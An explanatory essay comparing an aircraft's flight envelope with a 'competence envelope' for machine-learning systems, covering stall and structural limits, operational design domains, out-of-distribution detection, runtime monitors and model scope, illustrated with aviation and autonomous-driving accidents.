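# Defining a competence envelope for learned systems, compared with an aircraft's flight envelope

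## What is a flight envelope, and what would its counterpart for a learned system have to do?

A flight envelope is the range of airspeeds, altitudes, load factors and similar quantities within which engineers have shown that an aircraft flies safely. (Load factor is lift divided by weight, which pilots give in units of g. It is 1 in level flight.) Below a certain speed, the wing cannot hold the aircraft up. Above another speed, or in too hard a turn, the structure bends or breaks. Pilots learn these limits as numbers. On modern airliners with electronic flight controls, the computers use the same numbers and can resist or block a command that would exceed them.

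Software that learns from data has no such established boundary. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images may work on most streets and fail on some, and its engineers would like to know where it stops working, ideally early enough to hand the car back to a driver. A competence envelope is a boundary around the conditions in which a system does its task acceptably well. Whether a learned system can have a useful one depends on what makes a flight envelope work, which is in large part physics.

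### Why a wing stalls

NASA's *Lift Equation* gives the lift $L$ on a wing as

$$L = C_L \cdot \frac{\rho V^2}{2} \cdot A$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the airspeed and $A$ the wing area. The lift coefficient $C_L$ soaks up everything else: the wing's shape, its tilt into the oncoming air, the air's viscosity and compressibility. Aerodynamicists can calculate it for some simple shapes at small tilts. Otherwise, NASA notes, they generally find it by experiment, so even this textbook piece of physics has a measured number in the middle of it.

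The tilt is called the angle of attack. As it increases, the lift coefficient rises to a peak and then drops in a stall, because the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), puts the critical angle, where the stall begins, at roughly 16 to 20 degrees depending on the design. According to its handbook for pilots, a given aircraft always stalls at the same angle, whatever its speed or weight.

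Speed comes in because a slower wing needs a larger angle to produce the same lift. At the point of stall the lift coefficient has its maximum value, $C_{L\max}$, and the lift equals the load factor $n$ times the weight $W$. Solving for speed gives

$$V_{\text{stall}} = \sqrt{\frac{2nW}{\rho A\, C_{L\max}}} = \sqrt{n}\; V_{1g}$$

where $V_{1g}$ is the stall speed in straight and level flight.

In a turn, the lift tilts with the wings, and only its vertical part, $L\cos\varphi$ for a bank angle $\varphi$, opposes the weight. To hold its height, the aircraft needs $L\cos\varphi = W$, from which *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter of an Embry-Riddle textbook, derives the load factor $n = 1/\cos\varphi$. Since the cosine of 60 degrees is one half, a level turn at 60 degrees of bank takes 2 g, and an aircraft that stalls at 60 knots with its wings level stalls in that turn at 60 × √2, or about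 85 knots. A pilot who rolls into the turn at 80 knots goes from 20 knots above the stall speed to about 5 knots below it.

| Bank angle in a level turn | Load factor | Stall speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00 g | 60 knots |
| 30° | 1.15 g | 64 knots |
| 45° | 1.41 g | 71 knots |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 85 knots |
| 75° | 3.86 g | 118 knots |

Airspeed is a good stand-in for angle of attack, which determines whether a wing stalls, as long as the pilot also knows the load factor.

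### The structural and speed limits

The strength of the airframe sets the upper edge of the envelope. Embry-Riddle gives the usual limits for a large airliner as +2.5 g and about −1 g. The FAA gives limits of 3.8 g for small aircraft in the normal category and 6 g for acrobatic ones. The structure must carry this "limit load" without permanent damage. It must also carry one and a half times as much, the "ultimate load", without breaking, though regulators accept some permanent bending at that point.

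Engineers plot the stall and strength limits on one chart, the V–n diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The stall limit is a rising curve on the left, and the structural limit is a flat line across the top. For the aircraft that stalls at 60 knots and has a 3.8 g limit, the two meet at 60 × √3.8, or about 117 knots. This is the manoeuvring speed, V<sub>A</sub>. Below it, the wing stalls before the pilot can pull hard enough to exceed the limit load. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an airliner must meet its strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the outline.

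The right-hand boundary of the envelope is a maximum speed, and designers have to leave a margin below it. eCFR's *Design airspeeds*, the current online text of the same regulations, gives two ways to set that margin. The simpler is to keep the design cruising speed at or below 80% of the design dive speed, so an aircraft designed to cruise at 320 knots needs a structure good for 400. The other is to calculate how much speed the aircraft would gain in a hypothetical upset, in which it leaves steady cruise, descends for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and pulls out at 1.5 g. The margin must be at least as large as that gain, and also large enough to allow for gusts, instrument errors and production differences between airframes.

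### How engineers find the edge

Engineers calculate a first outline of the flight envelope, then run tests to determine how much of it pilots may use. To test strength, they mount a complete airframe in a rig on the ground and apply loads like those in flight, up to the ultimate load. According to Embry-Riddle, the test airframe must match the production aircraft, with no extra reinforcement.

The speed limit is harder to set because of flutter, an oscillation in which the airflow feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a wing or tail faster than the structure can get rid of it. Flutter can destroy an aircraft quickly. To detect it early, test crews monitor damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away. Damping changes with flight conditions, and a downward trend is a warning. Tech Briefs reports that the edge of the envelope was traditionally either the highest speed the engine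 could produce or, with a 15% margin, the point where the damping trend suggested that flutter might be near.

Methods that use only flight data should predict the flutter speed accurately at test points close to flutter, but those are the points test crews most want to avoid. A second Tech Briefs article describes the flutterometer, a model-based tool that gives a deliberately conservative estimate, and recommends starting at low speed with that estimate.

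Engineers apply the same caution to whole test programmes. NASA's X-59, an experimental supersonic aircraft, began its "envelope expansion" in March 2026. For the second flight, NASA planned to start at a condition from the first, about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, and run checks there before going to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's builder, reports in *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026) that it had made nine flights by late April, reaching about Mach 0.95 and 43,000 feet. On 12 June it flew at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, the conditions for its later noise trials, according to AvioRadar's *NASA's X-59 reaches speed and altitude for future quiet supersonic flights* (2026). It had flown 25 times by 21 August, and NASA (2026) was still using each flight to check its models and predictions; a result that matches the model at one test point also supports the model's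 prediction for the next.

### Envelope protection

Once engineers know an aircraft's limits, an envelope protection system can use readings such as airspeed, angle of attack and load factor to calculate how close the aircraft is to a limit, and intervene at some margin before it gets there. On the Airbus A320, the first airliner with full protection, the computers ignore any part of a sidestick command that would take the wing past a set angle of attack. When an A320 lost both engines to a bird strike in January 2009 and came down on the Hudson River, this protection allowed the captain to hold the stick fully back without stalling. On the Boeing 777, pilots instead feel increasing resistance, which they can override with enough force.

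Pilots have objected that a hard limit could kill someone. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, recovered from a near-vertical dive by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. The pull-out damaged the tail but saved the aircraft, and a computer that enforced the limit would have prevented it. Airbus answered that a protected aircraft would never have got into the dive. Both points seem right, but the pilots' point is about recovering from a dive and Airbus's is about avoiding one.

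A less debatable weakness is that protection depends on accurate sensor readings. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that sense airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong because it received a false angle-of-attack reading.

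### What makes the boundary usable

A flight envelope is useful mainly because of five properties, and a competence envelope would need each of them or a substitute.

- It has few variables. Airspeed, load factor, altitude and weight cover most of it, and engineers can draw it on a page.
- Instruments measure those variables, or something very close to them, throughout the flight. Nobody has to wait for the stall to learn that the aircraft is slow.
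- Known physics ties the variables to the failure. One stall test at 1 g and a square root give the stall speed at 2 g.
- The aircraft usually approaches the edge gradually. Speed bleeds away over seconds, and damping declines from one test point to the next, which leaves time to act.
- Tested margins lie between the permitted region and the failure: the factor of 1.5 on strength, the 15% on flutter, the gap between cruising and dive speed.

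Air France 447 lost the second of these and kept the rest, and that was enough to take the protection away.

### What moves the edge, and what the diagram omits

Every V–n diagram holds for one weight and one configuration, in practice a clean and undamaged aircraft. As little as 0.8 millimetres of ice on the upper surface of the wing cuts lift by 25%, according to the FAA. If the maximum lift coefficient falls by that much, the stall speed rises by a factor of 1/√0.75, and the aircraft that stalls at 60 knots with a clean wing stalls at about 69 knots. Ice also makes the airflow separate at a smaller angle of attack, so an angle-of-attack limit set for the clean wing is too high. A hole in the wing reduces the load it can carry before it fails, and the airspeed indicator does not show this reduction.

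Engineers can also extend the envelope. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) describe how NASA's X-56A, an uncrewed research aircraft, flew beyond its flutter speed because an active control system suppressed the oscillation. The safe region depended on both the airframe and its software, so a software fault would have shrunk it at once.

American Airlines Flight 587 exposed a worse problem than these cases, which leave the diagram's axes unchanged. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, crashed just after take-off from New York on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The first officer had made five full rudder inputs, alternating left and right, and the resulting loads tore off the vertical stabiliser, the upright part of the tail. Investigators found that many airline pilots misunderstood the manoeuvring speed, V<sub>A</sub>, believing that below it they could move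 the controls however they liked without damaging the structure.

The design rules had never guaranteed that. They cover a single full input about one axis. They do not cover repeated reversals, or full inputs about two axes together, at any speed. The V–n diagram plots airspeed against the load on the wings, so it shows neither the sideways load on the tail nor the pilot's recent inputs. A rudder reversal made while the nose is already swinging adds a new load to an existing one, so the tail could break off while the aircraft was still inside the envelope on the diagram.

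The FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) addressed the problem with a warning in the flight manual that rapid and large alternating control inputs may cause structural failure at any speed. When a member of the public asked how a pilot would know what "rapid and large" meant, the FAA replied that the dictionary definitions were sufficient. That is probably adequate for pilots, who never need to make such inputs. But this part of the boundary is now stated in words, and a computer cannot compare it with instrument readings until someone converts it to numbers.

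*Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022) distinguishes the "safety control envelope", where an operation can in fact be kept safe, from the "operational limits assumptions", where people take the limits to be. For example, procedures may cap the speed of an aircraft exiting the runway at 30 knots, while the aircraft might actually lose directional control at 20 knots on ice or 45 knots on a dry, gently curved exit. Assumed limits can be wrong because they rest on average performance or a false assumption, or because they leave out a significant parameter. The last of these fits Flight 587. The Foundation also concedes that people sometimes learn only in hindsight where the real envelope lay.

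### Woods's competence envelope

The term "competence envelope" comes more from work on organisations and complex technology than from machine learning. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped to found resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with surprise. In *Resilience is a Verb*, he describes robustness as adjusting a system's competence envelope to handle disruptions that its designers have modelled well. He treats behaviour at and beyond the envelope's edge separately. A brittle system collapses there, while one with "graceful extensibility" carries on by finding new resources or ways of working, as an emergency department does when it borrows staff and space from the rest of the hospital after a mass-casualty accident.

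Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, treats the boundary as a transition zone that can be crisp or blurred, fixed or moving, well understood or misunderstood. He argues that every system has such a boundary because resources are finite and conditions change. Its location is uncertain and keeps shifting, and the people responsible for the system easily become overconfident about where it is. In an interview with Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), he calls the cause "model surprise", in which the world changes and people's picture of how the system fits it is no longer true. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a Surfing Complexity blog essay on Woods and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, adds that Woods's envelope has several boundaries, and crossing any of them can lead to an accident.

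This claim is stronger than the one about ice, because ice moves a known edge by an amount that engineers can estimate, while model surprise can come along an axis that isn't on the chart. Woods's evidence consists mainly of case studies of hospitals, military operations and accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Such studies can establish that a boundary moved and that people failed to notice, but they don't give a rate of movement or show that a trained model behaves like a hospital. Woods does apply the idea to machines. He writes in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that he has pointed to brittleness as an obstacle for autonomous systems since 1987, and that others have played it down by trusting the next advance in AI to remove it. In practice, an envelope that engineers establish at approval needs checking afterwards.

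### What a learned system offers in place of instruments

The core of a learned system is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Training sets their values, and no programmer writes a definition of, for example, "pedestrian". In the most common form of training, an algorithm runs the model on an example whose correct answer is known, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The algorithm repeats this many times across a large collection of examples. The finished model gives good answers on most of that collection and, if the training went well, on new inputs of the same sort.

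The phrase "of the same sort" can be defined formally. Engineers treat the training examples as random draws from a source that yields sunny streets often, snowstorms rarely and the sea bed never. The probabilities with which the source yields each kind of input make up the training distribution. An input from some other source is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The source is a useful idealization, because engineers have only the examples and nobody has the formula that produced them. The training distribution also differs from the operational design domain, the list of conditions for which the maker says the system should work.

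Many models give a confidence score along with each answer. In an image classifier, this is usually the largest of a set of numbers that add up to 1, one for each possible answer. On familiar inputs, a score of 0.97 for "pedestrian" may mean close to a 97% chance of being right. But while an airspeed indicator has its own tube in the airflow, a model computes the score from the same parameters as the answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can make the score wrong too.

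A monitor is a component that runs beside the model and can reject its output or raise an alarm. It computes its own score, perhaps from the model's confidence score or from how much the input resembles the training data, and raises the alarm when that score passes a threshold that engineers have chosen. It can make two kinds of error: false alarms, where it flags a case that the model would have handled well, and misses, where it passes a case that the model gets wrong.

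Suppose a model labels 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. At one threshold, the monitor flags 40 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 correct labels, giving 10 misses and 95 false alarms. About 70% of its 135 alarms are false, even though it flags only 10% of the correct labels, because correct labels are so much more common than errors. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

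Researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose higher scores mean worse cases, and two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 while three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare bad cases are, so when they are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

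The monitor's score therefore has to do the job that airspeed and angle of attack do for a pilot, but it is at a disadvantage on all five properties. A single colour image from an ordinary high-definition camera contains about six million numbers, which the monitor must reduce to one or a few that bear on failure. The monitor can't measure directly whether an answer is wrong, because the correct answer comes later or never. There is no square-root law to carry a test result from one condition to another, so engineers have to test the monitor on cases where they know the answer and judge how closely those cases resemble the ones it will meet in use. The system may not approach failure gradually, because the next image may differ completely from the last. An alarm meant to bring in a human driver or a simpler controller also has to come early enough for them to act. Where warning signs build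 up in advance, engineers can gain some of that time by lowering the alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms.

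## How do approved operating conditions, training data and actual competence differ?

A carmaker might train its automated driving software on motorway footage and approve it for motorways in daylight. The software will handle some scenes correctly and mishandle others. Its competence envelope is the boundary around the scenes it handles correctly. The approved conditions and the training data have their own boundaries, and engineers are tempted to use these instead because they are easier to establish. Engineers can write down the approved conditions and look through the training data, but they can check the software's answers only where they already know the right ones.

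### Approved conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend a system or component to work. The term comes from the car industry, where the engineering body SAE International defined it in J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation. Ryan and McDermid quote the definition in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* It covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A company could use an ODD to approve a system for dry motorways with a central barrier, for example.

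The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept most of SAE's wording for the ODD but applies it at a different level. Under the agency's definition, given in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), the ODD belongs to an "AI/ML constituent", which contains the learned model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA uses the term "operational domain" for the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a carmaker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's operational domain, not to EASA's ODD.

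In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA says it wants two levels of description because the conditions described for a whole system are usually too coarse for choosing training data. "Clear daylight" may be enough for the system, but the people collecting images for its camera need ranges for brightness, contrast and blur.

In practice an ODD is a list of parameters with permitted ranges. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort these parameters into three groups in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*: the environment (weather, or image brightness for an optical sensor), the operation (altitude, speed, angle of attack) and the system's own health, such as whether it must operate with a failed sensor. Where it matters, the list should also state how often each value occurs. A range of 0 to 15,000 feet doesn't show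 whether take-offs at 14,000 feet will happen daily or once a year, and a model trained on very few of them may perform badly at that altitude.

### Where the aviation rules stand

Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation had no finished certification process for AI-based systems. Existing standards are designed for software that engineers build from written requirements, while a learned model gets its behaviour from data. EASA's 2024 concept paper offers guidance in the meantime.

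The agency published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, according to EASA's (2026) summary for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. Public comments closed in March 2026. The agency had still not responded to them in September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

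The industry standard is unfinished too. SAE's G-34 committee and WG-114, a working group of the European standards body EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft "process standard" for aeronautical products implementing AI. The draft's title has since become more modest, replacing "process standard" with "development and assurance considerations" and AI with "machine learning". EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

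EASA's guidance requires applicants to show that the ODD is complete, which will be hard whatever the final wording. Stefani (2026) explains this as proving that they have verified the system across all the relevant conditions it might encounter, with no safety gaps inside the boundary. Stefani sees a fundamental gap between this requirement and the usual ODD, which is often just a list. For example, ten parameters, each divided into ten bands, give ten billion combinations, so engineers can test only a sample and have to argue that the system is also safe in the rest.

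### Giving part of a flight envelope to a learned model

Kaakai and colleagues, whose approach is one of the foundations of the joint standard, illustrate ODDs with a notional aircraft's flight envelope, plotted by altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). They assign the take-off part of the envelope to a component that contains a learned model.

The component has to work from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. (The lowest airfields, near the Dead Sea, are more than 1,200 feet below sea level.) But the engineers in the example have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to 0 feet and above. The component must still handle a take-off at −1,000 feet, which it can do by using ordinary code to send any input with an altitude below zero to an alternative function instead of the model.

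This is a very good boundary by the standards of learned systems, with one measured quantity, one threshold and a fallback ready when the threshold is crossed. But the threshold marks where the data ended. Nobody in the example has found that the model fails at −50 feet, or that it works everywhere above zero.

Real traffic may also fall outside the specification. Heavy aircraft such as freighters can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service. In the second case, the component's real operating region extends to perhaps Mach 0.5.

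| Region | Mach number | Altitude | What sets the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component, in actual use | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | The aircraft that turn up |
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | The written requirement |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft | The available training data |

The regions are not full rectangles. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet would fall within both of the model's ranges, but no runway is that high, so the envelope excludes that corner.

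### Inputs that pass every check

Kaakai and colleagues classify inputs by their position relative to an ODD. Nominal data lie in its interior. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, a corner case has two or more, and an outlier lies outside the ODD. An input's label can change with the ODD used. For example, a take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is a corner case for the component's ODD but an outlier for the model's. The model must give correct answers in the interior of its ODD, at its edges and at its feasible corners, so testers need data from all three.

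Comparing input values with the listed ranges is enough to find an outlier if the values are correct, but sometimes they aren't. Suppose an aircraft is at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet, far above the take-off region, and a scaling error turns the altitude into 2,000 feet. The input now looks like an ordinary take-off, and the model answers for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input an inlier. As a defence, they suggest a second, dissimilar source for the same quantity, so that the component can compare the two.

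A more awkward kind of input has correct numbers and satisfies every stated parameter, yet belongs outside the ODD because the designers never listed the parameter that makes it different. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data. (Machine-learning researchers often use that word for a new-class input, one whose correct answer is not among those the model can give, such as a frog shown to a model that knows only cats and dogs.)

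The example depends on air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed is a lower Mach number on a hot day. An aircraft at 14,000 feet registers Mach 0.225 at a speed that would have been Mach 0.3 in the air where the engineers collected their data. The model responds as it would to an ordinary, slower take-off. Altitude and Mach number are both within their limits, and no limit is set for temperature.

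The drop in Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225 is exaggerated. For a given airspeed, Mach number is inversely proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so that drop would require an absolute temperature about 1.78 times as high, or roughly 190 °C at 14,000 feet. On a day 30 °C warmer than standard, the reading would be about 0.284. The mechanism is still real, and a small discrepancy may be harder to notice than a large one.

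Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring in operation may be unable to detect these inputs, because designers who could detect them would have listed the relevant parameter. This seems a little too strong, since designers can fail to list something that a sensor already records, such as air temperature on an airliner. The argument is much stronger where no sensor records the missing quantity. Even then, the model's output may occasionally fall outside a plausible range, which a simple check can catch. Otherwise, engineers have to identify the parameter before approval, or find it afterwards in service data and add it to the ODD as a new dimension.

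American Airlines Flight 587 is an example from conventional aviation of a missing parameter, because the V–n diagram does not show the sideways load on the tail.

### What counts as in-distribution

An operational design domain (ODD) is a document that people can read and correct. The training distribution, by contrast, is an idealization, and engineers usually can't tell by inspecting an input whether it is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training examples.

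In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem by varying image brightness. They took a neural network trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. They then brightened the test images in steps and measured the network's accuracy at each step.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images |
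| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 196 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 448 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 621 |

This is covariate shift, a change in how the inputs look that leaves the correct answers unchanged, and it has no obvious cut-off. At factor 2 the network's accuracy has fallen by 13 percentage points, but it still gets four images in five right. At factor 4 it gets most of them wrong, but it is still right nearly four times as often as random guessing among ten classes.

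An engineer can choose a cut-off by deciding how much error is acceptable. Drawing straight lines between the measurements, an engineer who needs 90% accuracy would put it at a factor of about 1.3, and one who can accept 50% would put it at about 3.3. Both limits depend on that decision and on one network's results, so they mark competence at a chosen level of accuracy. The training data alone give no reason to prefer either.

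According to Guérin and colleagues, researchers who test out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors generally count the test images that came with the training set as in-distribution, then build an OOD set from another collection or by altering images. This makes experiments possible, but it doesn't give engineers a rule for deciding whether a camera image of a slightly overexposed street is in-distribution.

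The convex hull of the training examples, the set of all their weighted averages, doesn't give a usable boundary for familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new inputs as large as images almost never fall inside this hull, even when test images come from the same collection as the training images.

A simplified calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose each example consists of 3,000 independent numbers and the training set has 1,000 examples. For any one of the numbers, a new example from the same source falls between the smallest and largest training values with probability 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. For all 3,000 at once, the probability is

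$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.0025$$

or about one in 400, and lying inside the convex hull is a stricter condition still. The pixels of a real image depend heavily on one another, so this is no estimate for photographs. It does show how an input can be ordinary in each respect and still lie outside the range of the examples in some respect or other.

Guérin and colleagues mention a definition under which a set of images is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold. This definition is unambiguous once someone has picked the threshold, and it makes the label depend on the model. Because the label applies to a whole set, it could show that performance has declined over a month, but not whether to trust the next image.

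### Model scope

The boundary of competence has a much cleaner definition. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs, $f(x)$ the model's answer to input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of the model as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{\, x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x) \,\}$$

which is the set of inputs that the model gets right. For tasks where an answer can be more or less accurate, such as estimating the distance to another car, engineers would replace equality with a tolerance. The perfect monitor for $f$ accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects all others.

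Nobody can compute this set in full, because that would require knowing $\Omega(x)$ for every input, and an engineer who knew that would not need the model. Engineers can only estimate the set from inputs with known answers.

The scope also belongs to one particular trained model. Changing the architecture or any of the learned parameters will probably change the scope, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each label 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. They may get the same 50 images wrong, or two entirely different sets of 50, in which case they agree on the correct label for only 900. A monitor that caught all the old model's errors might then catch none of the new one's, even though the accuracy is identical. By contrast, two airframes made from the same drawings stall at nearly the same speed, so a test on one is good evidence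 about the other.

Scope is also finer-grained than a competence envelope. An envelope encloses conditions, and under almost any condition a model will get some inputs right and others wrong. At the original brightness, the CIFAR10 network is well inside any reasonable envelope, yet 6.3% of the images are outside the network's scope. An engineer might draw an envelope around the conditions in which the error rate stays below 10%, but a system inside that envelope could still be wrong on the next input. By contrast, a pilot who keeps an aircraft's angle of attack below the critical value can count on the wing not to stall.

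### Where the boundaries come apart

Dario and colleagues show the ODD, the in-distribution region and the model scope in a single diagram. They draw the in-distribution region inside the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data that represent the approved conditions, and the model scope only partly overlaps the in-distribution region. They acknowledge that some of this is convention. In principle the ODD and the training distribution could be unrelated, and when they compared a public set of runway images with the ODD for a landing system, only about 64% of the training images lay inside it. A model may also give correct answers outside its ODD, but they omit those cases from the diagram because, they argue, nobody should be giving the model such inputs.

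In Guérin and colleagues' brightness series, the network correctly labels a cat in an image at the highest brightness, although the image looks quite unlike the training photographs. A monitor that rejected this image for being unfamiliar would raise a false alarm. Such false alarms can outnumber the useful ones. For example, a monitor that rejected every image at brightness factor 2 would discard 804 correct answers per 1,000 images to stop 196 errors.

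In the same series, the network labels an unaltered test photograph of a frog as a ship. This image is in-distribution by the usual convention, so a perfect OOD detector would accept it, along with every other original test image the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues then measured how much such cases distort the ranking of monitors.

A learned system can make a fatal error inside approved conditions. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ryan and McDermid, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost information about her path when it did. It also failed to warn the distracted safety driver. The car was driving itself at night, in dry weather, on a route Uber had chosen for its tests. An ordinary list of approved roads, weather and times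 of day would have permitted the trip.

US investigators found that the design of Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber could have excluded these pedestrians from the ODD, since SAE's definition allows conditions about traffic, but this would achieve very little on a public road. The car failed to detect the pedestrian, and without detecting the pedestrian it could not register that it had left the approved conditions.

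### Are ODDs in the wrong terms?

Ryan and McDermid, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, argue from cases like this that the reasons approved operating conditions work for physical components and human operators don't apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems. An approved temperature range makes sense for a physical component because engineers built the component for that range and a simple sensor can check it. A human operator understands the operating conditions in much the same way as the designers, and can act when something is outside them. People write ODDs in terms that make sense to people, such as rain, road markings and other road users, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers.

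They show that YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. An operational design domain (ODD) for city driving would be unlikely to exclude that street. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain is difficult for a network because it is difficult for people. Guérin and colleagues have a similar doubt about a collection of out-of-distribution images selected by two human annotators, because what people find odd or difficult may not be difficult for the network. If this is right, a longer and more careful ODD "will plug a few more holes", as Ryan and McDermid put it, but may leave engineers overconfident.

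Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers use the human-defined operational design domain (ODD) to design the model, then examine the finished model to find out where it works. Safety analysts would translate any gaps between the two into real-world terms and look for ways to manage them. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else would deal with it better. The translation is likely to be difficult, and each retraining may move the gaps. Ryan and McDermid offer no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Their examples show that networks fail inside human-defined domains, but not how often.

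Supporters of ODDs mostly intend them for other uses. For EASA, an ODD is a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data, and later for monitoring the data the system receives in operation. Werner and colleagues add that its ranges let developers check whether a data set is complete and representative, and decide how the component should behave when an input falls outside them. Kaakai and colleagues work out, for each category of input, what could go wrong and which part of the system should handle it. Some of their parameters, such as contrast and blur, describe the numbers a network receives more closely than "fog" does.

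The ODD is also practical to monitor. A monitor usually compares readings with fixed limits, often using sensors other than the one that feeds the model, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rules of this kind. They also admit that the idea of an ODD is awkward, since developers often turn to machine learning precisely because nobody can fully specify the task and its conditions.

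These uses hold up fairly well against the criticism. An ODD works much like a contract in that it settles what the maker has to test, and whether a take-off at Mach 0.5 was the maker's responsibility. Ryan and McDermid's objection applies when someone treats a system's being within its ODD as evidence that its next answer is right. EASA's demand for completeness comes close to encouraging this inference, since an applicant can demonstrate completeness only for the parameters that someone thought to list.

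Testing the model could sometimes improve the ODD itself. If tests showed that a car's pedestrian detector failed when the sun was low and straight ahead, the maker could add a limit on the sun's angle, which the car could calculate from its position, its heading and the time. A similar limit wouldn't work for the painted bus, because the car would need another vision system to check the street for pictures of vehicles, and that system would make mistakes of its own.

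## Does a learned system's competence form a region with a clear boundary?

A pilot who knows that an aircraft flies safely at 140 knots and at 160 knots doesn't need a separate test at 150. The safe conditions form a single region, and a few tests near its edge are enough to locate the boundary. A learned system's correct answers might also form such a region, or they might be mixed so finely with its errors that any boundary around them would enclose many mistakes. Good evidence supports both views, and much of the disagreement arises from the choice of quantities for the axes.

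### Counting the tests

With ten test levels for each parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and twenty give 10<sup>20</sup>. A computer running a billion tests a second would take about 3,200 years to test them all. An image has far more values to vary. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, consists of 150,528 numbers.

Safety margins also exclude a larger share of the region as the number of parameters grows. If engineers avoid the outer 10% at both ends of every range, they keep 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 64%, of a two-parameter region, but only 0.8<sup>20</sup>, about 1.2%, of a twenty-parameter one, where almost every point is close to some edge.

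The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a related difficulty with camera, lidar and radar data. Every input is far from every other when measured by raw values, so it is hard to define which inputs the training data cover.

None of this proves that competence is irregular. If each of the twenty parameters added its own fixed amount to the error rate regardless of the others, engineers could vary them one at a time and finish in about 200 tests. The air around a wing contains far more molecules than an image has pixels, yet angle of attack predicts the stall because the motions of individual molecules average out. High dimension is a problem only if details left off the envelope's axes can change whether the system performs correctly.

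### Adversarial examples

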